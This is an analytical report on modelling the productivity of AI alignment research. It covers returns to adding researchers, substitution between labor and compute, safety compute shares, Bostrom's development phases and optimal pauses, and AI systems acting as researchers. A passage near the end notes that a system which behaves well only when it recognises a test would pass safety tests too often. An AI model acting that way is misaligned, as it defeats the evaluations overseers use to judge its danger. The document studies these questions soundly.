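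To estimate r, Forethought compared the rate of software improvement with the growth of research effort, usually measured by the number of researchers in a field. For most fields it used ratios already published by Erdil and colleagues, including 1.4 for computer vision (range 0.8 to 2.4), so the two studies are not independent evidence. Forethought also made a rough calculation for computer algorithms in general. The median algorithm improved by 28 percent a year on large problems, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent a year, which suggests an r of around 4. Forethought advised particular caution about this figure.

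The remaining steps rest on judgment. Training methods combine with later improvements, such as fine-tuning and better tools around a model, and Forethought judged that this might raise r by up to a factor of two. It allowed perhaps another factor of two for new capabilities, which measures of efficiency miss. Its best guess was then about 1 to 4. But researchers made all of these historical gains while their supply of compute was growing, so Forethought lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware. That range includes both slowing and accelerating progress.

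More recent data have not settled the question. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected estimates that the efficiency of AI algorithms improves by a factor of 3 to 10 a year, and that headcount at leading AI companies has grown by a factor of 2 to 3 a year. If people were the only input, these estimates would put r between 1 and 3.3. However, compute has grown quickly too, and the headcount includes staff who do no research. Cunningham and colleagues propose weighting the growth of each input by its share of research spending, but found no public data on one input, the compute that companies use to run AI systems as researchers.

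Knowing r exactly would not determine λ. An r of 1.4 is consistent with both λ = 1 and β = 0.71, and λ = 0.25 and β = 0.18. Doubling the staff initially doubles the rate of progress in the first case but raises it by 19 percent in the second. Forethought's projections of the pace of progress leave out duplication, which amounts to setting λ at 1.

A modeler can still use the ratio to estimate how quickly progress would slow over the years if alignment behaved like one of these fields. In the long run, each doubling of cumulative alignment research would divide the hazard by 2.6 at r = 1.4, but by only 1.25 at the economy-wide ratio of 0.32. Nobody has shown that alignment resembles either case.

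### Why the estimates may not carry over

The output of alignment research is much harder to measure than the output of software research. A chess program has a rating, and the compute an image classifier needs to reach a given accuracy is known. Even in software, Erdil and colleagues warn that researchers have to infer efficiency from a model because they cannot observe it directly, and that a new method may help large applications more than small ones. In alignment, researchers want to measure the hazard of a catastrophe that has not happened. They can track how often a model misbehaves on a particular test, but the field has few tests that most teams share, and a better score may not mean a proportionally smaller hazard in stronger models.

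The field's short history also makes λ hard to estimate. If a modeler counts only specialists, whose numbers have grown from a small base, research input rises faster than under a broader count, and the modeler will infer lower returns from the same progress.

Erdil and colleagues note that the newest researcher may be less productive than the average one, which a simple headcount doesn't capture. If a field hires its most promising candidates first, doubling the staff less than doubles the research input, and the measured λ falls even without any duplication. But McAleese argues that if progress depends mostly on the best researchers, a larger pool still helps, because its most talented member is likely to be better.

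Alignment may have the opposite bias to chess, since companies and funders could hire more researchers because the problem looks harder. Staff numbers would then rise while progress was slow, and a simple regression would underestimate λ.

### Whether alignment researchers "stack"

Some people doubt that λ for alignment is anywhere near 1, regardless of the figures from other fields. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argues that skilled alignment researchers do not "stack", because each pursues a separate direction. Two programmers can split a known task, but two researchers with different ideas of how to solve alignment each have a whole problem to solve. If each approach would take one researcher ten years, hiring a second researcher gives the field two ten-year projects, both still unfinished after five years.

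This differs from the duplication that λ usually represents. People following separate directions do not repeat one another's experiments, so they waste less effort than people in a crowded field. Soares's argument also depends on the premise that their results cannot be added together.

Whether that premise holds depends on the measure of progress. Suppose each of four researchers produces a method that removes 10 percent of the hazard, and the methods work independently. Together they leave 66 percent of the hazard, which is the result of adding four equal contributions to S, so four researchers make four times as much progress as one. If alignment is instead a single problem on which partial progress has no value, four half-finished solutions do not reduce the risk.

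But even for a single problem, pursuing separate directions raises the chance that one succeeds. If each researcher takes a different direction, and each direction has an independent 10 percent chance of working before the deadline, one researcher has a 10 percent chance of success, four have 34 percent and sixteen have 81 percent. The gain is much smaller if the directions share a flaw. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that none of the current approaches can work, and that otherwise each has an independent 20 percent chance. One researcher still has a 10 percent chance, but four have 30 percent, sixteen have 49 percent, and adding more can never raise the chance above 50 percent. A field in which everyone starts from similar assumptions would therefore gain little from growth after the first few dozen people, and Soares would be right about that field, though not for the reason he gives.

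More directions can also bring the first success forward. If each has the same small chance of a breakthrough every year, sixteen directions produce a first breakthrough sixteen times as fast on average, so λ is 1. If every direction takes exactly ten years, extra directions save no time and λ is 0. For an intermediate case, suppose each direction takes between 5 and 25 years, with every duration in that range equally likely. The first success then comes after 15 years on average with one direction, 9 years with four, and 6.2 years with sixteen. Going from one to four corresponds to a λ of 0.37, and going from four to sixteen to 0.27, because the average gets closer to the five-year minimum as directions are added.

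Soares's argument also fits some kinds of alignment work better than others. McAleese expects that many researchers could work on subproblems in parallel, though he also mentions diseconomies of scale and falling productivity per researcher. Parallel work is easiest when researchers can measure their results against the same test. If an engineer finds a way to make a model fail less often on a shared benchmark, another team can check the gain and build on it. Work of this type, such as testing models for dangerous behavior, should be easier to divide among researchers than a search for a new theory of how to specify a system's goals.

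Stockfish is a useful check on how much shared tests help. Its estimated λ is only 0.39, even though its contributors share a code base, one measure of success and a platform that tests proposed changes, which should make their work about as easy to divide as research can be. If that figure applies to people as well as to tests, a good benchmark makes parallel work possible but does not bring returns close to proportional. Alignment teams would also need to trust that the benchmark measures the right thing, because a field that divides its work efficiently around a poor test can improve its results on that test quickly without doing much to reduce the hazard.

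Suppose half of a field's current progress comes from empirical projects with λ = 0.8 and half from individual theoretical work with λ = 0.1. Doubling the staff in both halves speeds up overall progress by 41 percent, the same as a single λ of 0.5. This assumes that progress of one type can substitute for progress of the other. If the field needs both, and the empirical work depends on a theoretical advance, the theoretical work limits the pace. The return to hiring is then closer to that of theoretical work, which is harder to divide among researchers.

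### Choosing a value

The evidence supports a range better than a single number. Sequeira and Neves's average of 0.2 and the chess estimate of 0.39 are low, the 0.75 in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is an assumption, and a λ of 1 requires that researchers never get in one another's way. A λ of 0.5 is a reasonable central value for a field that mixes separate directions with empirical work, with 0.25 and 0.75 as alternatives. Gan's square-root rule does not support the central value, because it describes returns to the share of compute that goes to safety research, not returns to people.

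Before copying λ from a published model, the modeler should check which input the exponent applies to. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), λ is a "parallelization penalty" on researchers and compute combined. Doubling both multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, so doubling researchers alone increases it by less. If 1% more researchers raises the combined input by 0.5%, a λ of 0.8 corresponds to an exponent of about 0.4 on researchers alone, at least for small changes.

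The choice of λ has a large effect on estimated risk. In Gan's example, a 12-month pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. If the number of alignment researchers also doubled for those 12 months and then returned to its earlier level, with the hazard during the pause unchanged, the probability would fall to about 35 percent at λ = 0.25, 29 percent at λ = 0.5 and 18 percent at λ = 1. Doubling the staff therefore lowers the probability by a further 5 to 22 percentage points, depending on λ, which nobody has estimated for alignment.

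## Adding compute to the model

Doubling the number of alignment researchers might achieve little if the new ones had no chips to run experiments on. The general equation, σ · L^λ · C^α, does not allow for this, because a given percentage increase in researchers always raises the rate of progress by the same percentage, however little compute each has. For the percentage gain from hiring to depend on the supply of compute, the model needs one more parameter, the elasticity of substitution.

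### Constant elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. An employer that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will then use ε percent more compute per researcher. Economists often assume that ε is the same for every mix of inputs, which gives the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) form:

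F(C, L) = [γ · C^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

F is the effective research effort, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. If C and L both start at 1, so does F, and doubling both inputs doubles F. The production function becomes dS/dt = σ · F^λ, so λ now describes crowding among people and compute together.

When ε is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so enough researchers can make up for almost any shortage of compute, and F grows without limit as L rises. When ε is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the scarce one limits how large F can get. The formula is undefined at exactly 1, but as ε gets close to 1 it approaches the Cobb-Douglas form, C^γ · L^(1−γ), which has diminishing returns but no upper limit.

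The table shows how F changes with labor when the weights are equal (γ = 1/2) and compute stays at 1.

| Elasticity ε | Twice the labor | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1.5 | 5.5 | 50.5 | none |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | 30.3 | none |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 | none |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 2.69 | 5.33 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |

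When ε = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes F = 1/(0.5/C + 0.5/L). With ten times the labor and the same compute, F is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1.82. Adding more labor can only shrink the 0.05 toward zero, so F never passes 2. At this elasticity the ceiling is 1/γ, where γ is the weight on compute, so a field with a compute weight of 0.2 would have a ceiling of 5.

For small changes, the elasticity hardly matters. Doubling labor raises F by 33 to 50 percent across the table, a narrower spread than the one between plausible values of λ. A modeler estimating the effect of hiring 50 percent more people can use Cobb-Douglas with little loss of accuracy. The elasticity becomes important when one input grows tenfold or more while the other stays fixed, as could happen if AI systems start doing much of the research.

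The elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute (ε) also matters when compute shrinks. Suppose a safety team loses half its compute, and the two inputs have equal weights. If they were perfect substitutes, the team could regain its earlier pace by hiring 50 percent more people. Under Cobb-Douglas (ε = 1), it would have to double its staff. At ε = 0.5, no number of new researchers would be enough.

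### What AI companies' spending implies about ε

Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale tried to estimate ε for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The full sample has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Their method relies on the companies' choices. If a company buys its research effort as cheaply as possible, the last dollar it spends on compute must add as much as the last dollar it spends on people. Otherwise it could move money from one to the other and do better. In the CES form, this condition gives

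ln(C/L) = ε · ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Plotted on logarithmic scales, compute per employee against relative wages should therefore form a straight line, and the slope of the line is ε.

Whitfill and Wu found a slope of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for uncertainty in the data. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies responded by putting a growing share of their spending into compute. In this baseline model, compute and labor replace each other easily.

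They then tried a different measure of compute. As AI companies train larger models, an informative experiment also needs to be larger, since a method that works on a small model may fail on a big one. The frontier-experiments model therefore replaces C with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

E = x · (research compute)/(training compute)

The factor x, which is at least 1, accounts for what researchers can learn from smaller experiments. If they can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth the size of the largest training run, x is 1,000. This change adds training compute to the regression as a second variable, and the estimate of ε drops to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). An elasticity of substitution cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, labor and experiments work only in fixed proportions, so extra researchers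 without extra experiments would add nothing.

The reversal occurs because chips became cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. The experiments grew in size faster than chip prices fell. The same rise in compute spending therefore looks like buying more of a cheaper input in one model and needing to keep paying for a more expensive one in the other.

Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they took one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This especially weakens the frontier-experiments model, because it makes the number of experiments constant by assumption. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression. Training compute then cancels from the left side, so the estimate depends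 only on whether headcount was lower, at a given scale of training, when people were expensive relative to chips. Headcount barely responded, so ε came out near zero. Companies hiring as fast as they could during a boom might show the same pattern whatever the true elasticity was.

The other inputs are rough too. The headcounts include operations and product staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. Most of the checks gave similar results, including one that used only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, and gave estimates of 2.30 and −0.01. However, recalculating compute prices lowered the baseline estimate to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe all their results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold between complements and substitutes.

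One reason to prefer the frontier-experiments version is that adding training compute to the regression completely changed the estimate. This should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. But the data for the baseline model are better.

### Objections to a low elasticity

A low elasticity for raw compute is hard to reconcile with the AI industry's history. If ε is 0.5 and chips become ten times cheaper relative to wages, companies should use about 3.2 times as much compute per researcher, and the ratio of their compute bill to their wage bill should fall to about a third of its former value. That ratio has instead grown. And if one input had become a hard bottleneck, the other would have lost nearly all its value, yet AI companies still pay high prices for both researchers and chips.

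This objection does not apply to a model that counts experiments. Compute has grown enormously, but so have the largest training runs, and the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run may have changed little. The relative supply of the two inputs may therefore have changed much less than compute has.

In the experiment-counting version, the number of experiments, E, stays constant if a company's research compute and its largest training run grow at the same rate. If the company also adds researchers at that rate, it will run up against the ceiling, even though it has more researchers and more compute. The company can loosen this bottleneck by keeping its models the same size for a while, because its growing compute then allows more experiments at that size.

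A deeper problem with the ceiling of 2 in the example is that it assumes the two inputs matter equally at the starting point. The same assumption, applied to a company with one slow researcher and a warehouse of chips, would imply that no amount of hiring could more than double its rate of progress. Companies now pay heavily for both inputs, which is some evidence that neither is a severe bottleneck today, but little evidence about how far either could grow before the other became a severe bottleneck.

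Treating all labor as identical may also understate how well labor can substitute for compute. A researcher who chooses experiments better could get the same information from fewer runs, even if ten more average researchers might not make up for a missing cluster of chips.

The Jones equation is an alternative without a ceiling. With compute added, it reads

dS/dt = σ · L^a · C^b · e^(−βS)

where a and b are separate exponents on labor and compute. When they add up to less than 1, doubling both inputs less than doubles the rate of progress. Returns to labor can be steeply diminishing in this form without ever reaching zero. At a = 0.25, ten times the labor multiplies progress by 1.78, nearly the same as the CES form at ε = 0.5 with equal weights. At a hundred times the labor, the Jones form gives 3.16 and the CES form gives 1.98. Data from a period in which labor grew tenfold could hardly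 tell them apart, so a modeler who projects a much larger increase is relying on the choice of formula.

### From capability research to alignment research

All of this evidence concerns research that makes AI more capable. Whitfill and Wu, like Forethought, asked whether AI research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips if better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on them. Their answer depends on the elasticity, ε. If ε is above 1, acceleration requires only that λ is larger than β. Under Cobb-Douglas, only the labor part of the effort grows, so (1 − γ) · λ has to exceed β. If ε is below 1, β has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find, which they think is fairly implausible.

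Safety knowledge lacks most of this feedback, because learning how to make models safer does not usually let a company run more of them. A low elasticity therefore limits alignment research more simply, by capping what extra labor can do.

Alignment research also uses a different mix of inputs. A theorist working on how to specify a system's goals needs very little compute, so γ is close to 0 and the elasticity hardly matters. Testing whether a new training method prevents deception in the strongest models may require training those models repeatedly. Such work resembles the near-frontier experiments that Whitfill and Wu describe, and extra researchers may help little without extra chips.

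Without an estimate of ε for alignment, Cobb-Douglas is a reasonable starting point, with ε = 0.5 as the pessimistic alternative. A modeler can lower γ, the weight on compute, for a field that does mostly conceptual work. For example, at ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, ten times the labor with the same compute multiplies effort by 3.57, about twice as much as with equal weights.

### A rule based on the share of compute

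Gan's equation has no elasticity, because it leaves researchers out. Its multiplier y depends only on s, the share of a company's total compute that goes to safety research:

y(s) = ψ + (1 − ψ) · (s/s₀)^α

The reference share s₀ is 5 percent, and ψ and α are both 1/2. Doubling the share to 10 percent gives y = 0.5 + 0.5 · √2 ≈ 1.21, so learning speeds up by about a fifth. If a company gave safety all of its compute, s/s₀ would be 20 and y would be 2.74, so learning would be less than three times as fast.

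The parameter ψ is the part of normal learning that needs no dedicated compute. Gan's example is what a company learns by studying its deployed models. The value of ψ greatly affects what compute can achieve, as the next table shows for α = 1/2.

| ψ | Learning with no safety compute | At twice the normal share | With all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 4.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.21 | 2.74 |
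| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.04 | 1.35 |

If ψ is high, safety progress depends mostly on calendar time, and a company gains little from moving chips to safety. This affects where extra safety compute should come from. A company can take it from its customers, which leaves the schedule for capability progress unchanged, or from capability research, which slows that schedule and gives all safety learning more time. In Gan's model, the case for slowing capability research gets stronger as ψ rises. At ψ = 0.9, slowing that research is the cheaper way to reduce risk, even if customers could use all the chips that the company would free by finishing it sooner.

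The rule also implies that the timing of safety compute matters more than its average share. In Gan's scenario, which lasts 18 months at full speed, taking compute from customers to raise the safety share to 14.8 percent throughout would speed up learning by 36 percent and lower the risk from 75 to 58 percent. For the same loss to customers, the company could spend 26 percent of its compute on safety until capability has covered 30 percent of the range, then return to 5 percent. This would lower the risk to 52 percent, because early knowledge reduces the hazard at every later stage and compute is less valuable to customers while models are weaker.

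ψ and α are both assumptions, and no data support the particular value of 1/2. The rule also cannot represent a company that hires a larger safety team without giving it more chips. The simplest repair is to multiply the two effects:

dS/dt = σ · L^λ · y(s)

With λ = 0.5, doubling both the safety staff and the safety share raises learning by 71 percent. This form behaves like Cobb-Douglas for moderate changes in the share, but a team that loses all its dedicated compute still works at half speed.

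### Share or amount

Under the rule, the speed of learning depends on the fraction of compute that goes to safety, not the amount. In Gan's scenario, a company's compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share provides twice as much compute after six months and eight times as much after 18, but learning is no faster under the rule.

One argument for this assumption is that safety experiments need more compute as models grow. If a useful experiment takes a fixed fraction of the compute needed to train the strongest model, and that training compute grows in step with the company's total compute, then a constant share of the total allows a constant number of experiments. The frontier-experiments model of capability research rests on the same reasoning. The argument is weaker for work that does not need the largest models, such as interpretability on a small model, because each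 doubling of the chip supply allows twice as many of those experiments.

If the compute-dependent half of learning grows with the square root of the amount of compute, then at a constant 5 percent share, learning would be about 1.9 times as fast after 18 months as at the start, and the company would accumulate about 38 percent more safety knowledge over those 18 months. Gan tests such a variant without changing the underlying hazards, and the probability of catastrophe at full speed falls from 75 percent to 59 percent. That is nearly as large a reduction as customers could achieve by funding a 14.8 percent share under the original rule.

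In a model based on the amount of compute, a later month of research is also worth more than an earlier one, as long as the chip supply keeps growing. A policy that freezes chip purchases along with capability would remove that advantage, so the modeler has to decide whether compute keeps growing during a delay.

### What developers report

Companies rarely publish how much compute they give to safety. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies disclose how much of their research is done by AI systems, how well they oversee AI agents and how they allocate compute, and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own numbers. Gan cites it as the source of the 6 percent figure for safety's share of research compute. That figure is based on best-effort labels for one week.

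Press accounts agree that Anthropic estimated safety work at 6 percent of its AI research compute for the week of July 13 to 20, but they disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* report that safety took about 12 percent of the compute used for AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead reports that AI-driven research made up 12 percent of all research compute. If so, the figure doesn't measure safety work. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives a range of 6 to 12 percent depending on the type of research, and calls the work safety monitoring. A modeler should use 6 percent until the meaning of the 12 percent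 is clear.

Business Today reports that Anthropic considers this estimate conservative and compute an imperfect measure of safety effort, because some safety research relies more on human expertise. Anthropic's October 2026 registration statement, as quoted by Gan, also says the company plans compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so an outside auditor would have no regular accounts of safety compute to check.

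The 6 percent is also a share of research compute, while s in Gan's rule is a share of all compute. Gan collects estimates that research and development made up half to three quarters of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute spending in 2024 and 2025. If the same range applied in July 2026, safety would have received about 3 to 4.5 percent of Anthropic's total compute, less than the 5 percent Gan assumes.

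Some compute counted as safety research may also make models more capable. Gan tests a case in which a unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research does. Raising the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent would then make capability progress about 2 percent faster. The effect on risk is small, but a larger overlap would cancel more of the benefit, and nobody has measured the overlap.

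OpenAI made a much larger commitment in July 2023, when it pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. It dissolved the team doing this work in May 2024, after the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike wrote at the time that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

The pledge fixed an amount of compute rather than a share, so a modeler who entered it as s = 20 percent would greatly overstate it. If OpenAI's compute had doubled every six months, the rate in Gan's scenario, its stock would have been 64 times its 2023 size by July 2026. Twenty percent of the 2023 stock would then equal about 0.3 percent of the total.

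Another figure of 20 percent appeared in August 2026, with a different meaning. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that new monitoring of its models would add about 20 percent to compute costs. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that this is 20 percent of the compute used to run the monitored models, and that the share varies widely with the workload. Inexpensive detectors check a model's internal activity, and AI agents investigate anything suspicious. This ongoing compute use can lower the hazard while the monitors are on, but it adds to the stock of safety knowledge only if researchers learn from what the monitors catch. In a model, it belongs with the monthly hazard of running a system, outside y(s).

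The starting share matters because the rule measures increases relative to it. Suppose a government required every company to spend 15 percent of its compute on safety. Under Gan's rule, learning would speed up by 62 percent at a company that now spends 3 percent, by 37 percent at one that spends 5 percent, and by 11 percent at one that already spends 10 percent. An error of a few percentage points in the reported share can change the estimated benefit severalfold.

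## Accounting for access to more capable models

The equations so far hold safety productivity, σ, constant, but stronger AI systems could raise it in two ways. They are more useful to study, because they resemble the eventual dangerous systems more closely than today's do, and they can do some of the research themselves.

To include this, the modeler can let σ depend on F, the capability of the most advanced model, which runs from 0 to 1. One simple form is

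σ(F) = σ₀ · m^F

where σ₀ is the productivity at F = 0, and m is the factor by which productivity rises by the time F reaches 1. At m = 4, research is twice as productive halfway through the range and four times as productive at the end. Nobody has measured m.

A rising σ is easy to confuse with depreciation, which lowers the value of old knowledge as capability rises. Both make late research worth more than early research. If early research is worth less because researchers were studying the wrong kind of system, the modeler can start with a low σ or let the stock of knowledge depreciate, but doing both counts the same loss twice.

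### Early work and late work

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) made a general case for late research before the current models existed. Ord argued that people see distant threats poorly, which he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer may then learn that another risk matters more, that a different part of AI safety was the critical one, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Later researchers know more about the threat and have better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specialized research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

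If that tenfold difference built up evenly over 30 years, σ would rise by about 8 percent a year. Ord gave no schedule, and most of the rise could come at the end, when researchers can see what the dangerous systems look like.

Other kinds of work are worth more when they come early. One is course setting, or checking whether the field is heading in the wrong direction, because an earlier correction benefits more years of work. Another is self-improvement, since a student who earns a degree at the start of a career has longer to use it. A third is growth, such as recruiting people who will recruit others. Ord thought that an hour of early movement building could produce a hundred hours of later work, and that labor spent on growth or on a better direction could plausibly be worth ten times as much as it otherwise would. His last reason for starting early, and the one he was least certain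 of, was that some research has stages that must be done in order.

In the production function, growth raises the number of researchers, L, in later years, while course setting and self-improvement raise later values of σ. None of the three adds much to safety knowledge at the time, so a model that counts only researchers' direct output undervalues a young field.

Ord's advice depended on how much time was left. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. He concluded that most of the AI risk was 25 to 35 years away. A movement that grows by 20 percent a year becomes about 95 times as large in 25 years, but only 1.7 times as large in three. A modeler who expects dangerous AI within a few years should therefore value growth much less than Ord did, and value direct research more.

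Even in 2014, Ord made exceptions for some early specialized research. He thought it could show whether a risk was credible, give the subject enough academic standing to attract other researchers, and help with fundraising, because a movement that stays abstract for too long is hard to sustain. He valued such research mainly for its effect on the size and direction of the field.

### Bostrom's phases

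Bostrom models rising productivity explicitly. In his simplest model, safety work removes the same proportion of the remaining risk every year. His multiphase model divides the time before launch at the point when artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes technically possible. He defines AGI loosely and does not distinguish it sharply from superintelligence.

Before that moment, in Phase 1, researchers can study weaker systems, develop theory and design techniques that seem likely to scale. Bostrom assumes moderate progress because they do not know the algorithms and architecture of the system that will matter. In Phase 2 they have that system and can run it in constrained environments, look for failures while slowly raising its capabilities, build oversight into it and use it to speed up the work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress lasting weeks to months (Phase 2a), followed by about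 a year of fast progress (2b). He expects researchers then to run short of tractable problems, with progress returning to roughly its Phase 1 rate for several years (2c). After that, progress becomes very slow and depends on fundamental research or new architectures (2d).

Each phase has an annual rate g, the fraction of the remaining risk that a year of work removes. Bostrom converts this to a continuous rate r = −ln(1 − g), multiplies it by the time spent in the phase, and adds up the results:

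p(T) = p₀ · e^(−R(T)), where R(T) = Σ rₖ · Δtₖ

Here p₀ is the probability of catastrophe if AGI were launched today, p(T) is the probability if it is launched at time T, and Δtₖ is the time spent in phase k before T. R corresponds to S but scales a probability directly, as the exponent in Jones's model does. The next table gives Bostrom's rates, the monthly addition to R, and the share of the risk present at the start of Phase 2 that remains at the end of each phase.

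| Phase | Length | Risk removed per year | Added to R per month | Share of risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years | 5% or 10% | 0.004 or 0.009 | – |
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | 0.100 | 70% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 0.024 | 52% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 0.004 or 0.009 | 40% or 31% |
| 2d | No end | 2% | 0.002 | Falls slowly |

The first 1.3 years with the real system cut the risk by 48 percent. The same cut would take 12.7 years at a Phase 1 rate of 5 percent a year, or 6.2 years at 10 percent.

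These rates are assumptions. Bostrom argues for the order of the phases but offers no data for the size of the burst, its length or the rate in any phase. Gan's fitted σ of 0.086 a month applies to ordinary research throughout. It is close to the peak of Bostrom's burst and 10 to 20 times Bostrom's Phase 1 rate. A modeler who starts from Gan's figure and then adds a burst would assume far faster progress than either Gan or Bostrom does.

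### Go quickly, then pause

Bostrom calculates how long to wait after AGI becomes possible before launching it. Faster safety progress makes it worth waiting for a lower risk. In the constant-rate model, launching is best once the risk has fallen to about 4 percent if safety work removes half of the remaining risk each year, but at about 21 percent if it removes a tenth each year. When progress slows from one phase to the next, the acceptable risk jumps upward, and launching can immediately become the best choice. Many of the best pauses therefore last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which is when Phases 2a, 2b and 2c end.

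If AGI were possible today and later safety progress ran at 5 percent a year, the best pause would be 3.6 months at an initial risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years at 80 percent or more. At 1 percent, the best choice would be to launch at once. Bostrom reports eight scenarios with seven initial risks each, and in 43 of the 56 cases the best pause is 1.3 years or less. A long Phase 1 shortens the pause because it has already lowered the risk. After 20 years of safety progress at 10 percent a year, an initial risk of 50 percent has fallen to about 6 percent, and a pause of 3.6 months is enough.

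Bostrom then lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1 as well. If Phase 1 would take five years at 5 percent a year and the initial risk is 50 percent, the best plan is to skip Phase 1, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years earlier than with no intervention. At an initial risk of 80 percent or more, the best plan keeps all five years and adds a pause of at least 2.2 years. Bostrom sums up the usual advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He does not present it as a policy recommendation, partly because real pauses can go wrong. For example, pausing too early may make people less willing to pause later, and chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends.

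The advice also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people now alive, who in his model have 40 years left on average without AGI and 1,400 years after a successful launch, so with every year of waiting, many of them die before they can gain a very long life. He leaves an analysis that includes future generations for later work, and notes that his 2003 paper found that very long delays could be best from that point of view if they lower existential risk. A modeler who wants to know only how far a delay lowers the probability of catastrophe can use Bostrom's phases without adopting these values, but the best pause lengths depend on them.

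Access to the real system also helps developers learn how dangerous it is. In another version of the model, developers don't know the risk at the start of Phase 2 and consider seven values from 1 to 99 percent equally likely. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20 percent, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The first test comes after about 2.2 months, when the average estimate has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. Passing lowers the estimate to about 24 percent, and failing raises it to about 64 percent. The best plan is then to let the test results determine the launch date, with an early launch if the system keeps passing. This depends on accurate tests, and a system that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would pass too often.

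### When a late pause is dangerous

In Bostrom's baseline model, the AI poses no danger during the pause, because any catastrophe happens at launch. He also tests a doubling of the ordinary death rate during Phase 2, which adds about 0.002 a month to the hazard. In Gan's model, the strongest system has a state hazard of 2.82 a month before any safety research. Eighteen months of research at Gan's fitted rate would lower this to about 0.6, which still means a 45 percent chance of catastrophe in a single month. The hazards differ because Gan's applies to systems that people are running and using, whereas Bostrom's researchers study a system under constraints. A pause at the end is therefore attractive only if developers can contain the system while they work on it.

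Even with perfect containment, a pause halfway through the capability range cannot reduce the hazard that comes before it, which is a quarter of the total in Gan's scenario. If research productivity is constant and there is no hazard during the pause, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 39 percent, while the same pause at the halfway point lowers it to about 51 percent. The later pause is better if research at the halfway point is more than about 1.9 times as productive as at the start, which requires m to be at least 3.6 in the formula above.

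Bostrom's model has no such trade-off, because all the danger comes at the end and research loses no value by being done late. It also assumes a single moment when the real system becomes available. If each generation of models resembles the next fairly closely, researchers' access and productivity both increase gradually, and there may be no burst to wait for.

### AI systems as researchers

An AI system that can do research is software, so a company with more chips can run more copies of it. The number of researchers then depends on compute:

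L = L_h + C_r / c

L_h is the number of human researchers, C_r is the compute that runs AI researchers, and c is the compute needed to do the work of one person. If AI systems do nearly all the research, L is roughly proportional to C_r. Suppose λ and α are both 0.5 and the company splits its research compute in fixed proportions between AI researchers and their experiments. Doubling the compute then doubles the rate of progress, whereas with a fixed human staff it would raise the rate by 41 percent. Halving c through better efficiency raises the rate by another 41 percent. Crowding affects AI researchers as it does people.

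The same systems can also speed up capability research. Suppose that dangerous AI is 24 months away at today's pace and safety research adds 0.086 a month to S, for a total of 2.06. If AI labor makes both kinds of research five times as fast, dangerous AI arrives in under five months, but S still reaches 2.06. If it makes capability research five times as fast and safety research only twice as fast, S reaches just 0.83, and the hazard is 3.4 times as high as in the first case. So the modeler needs to know how much AI speeds up safety research relative to capability research.

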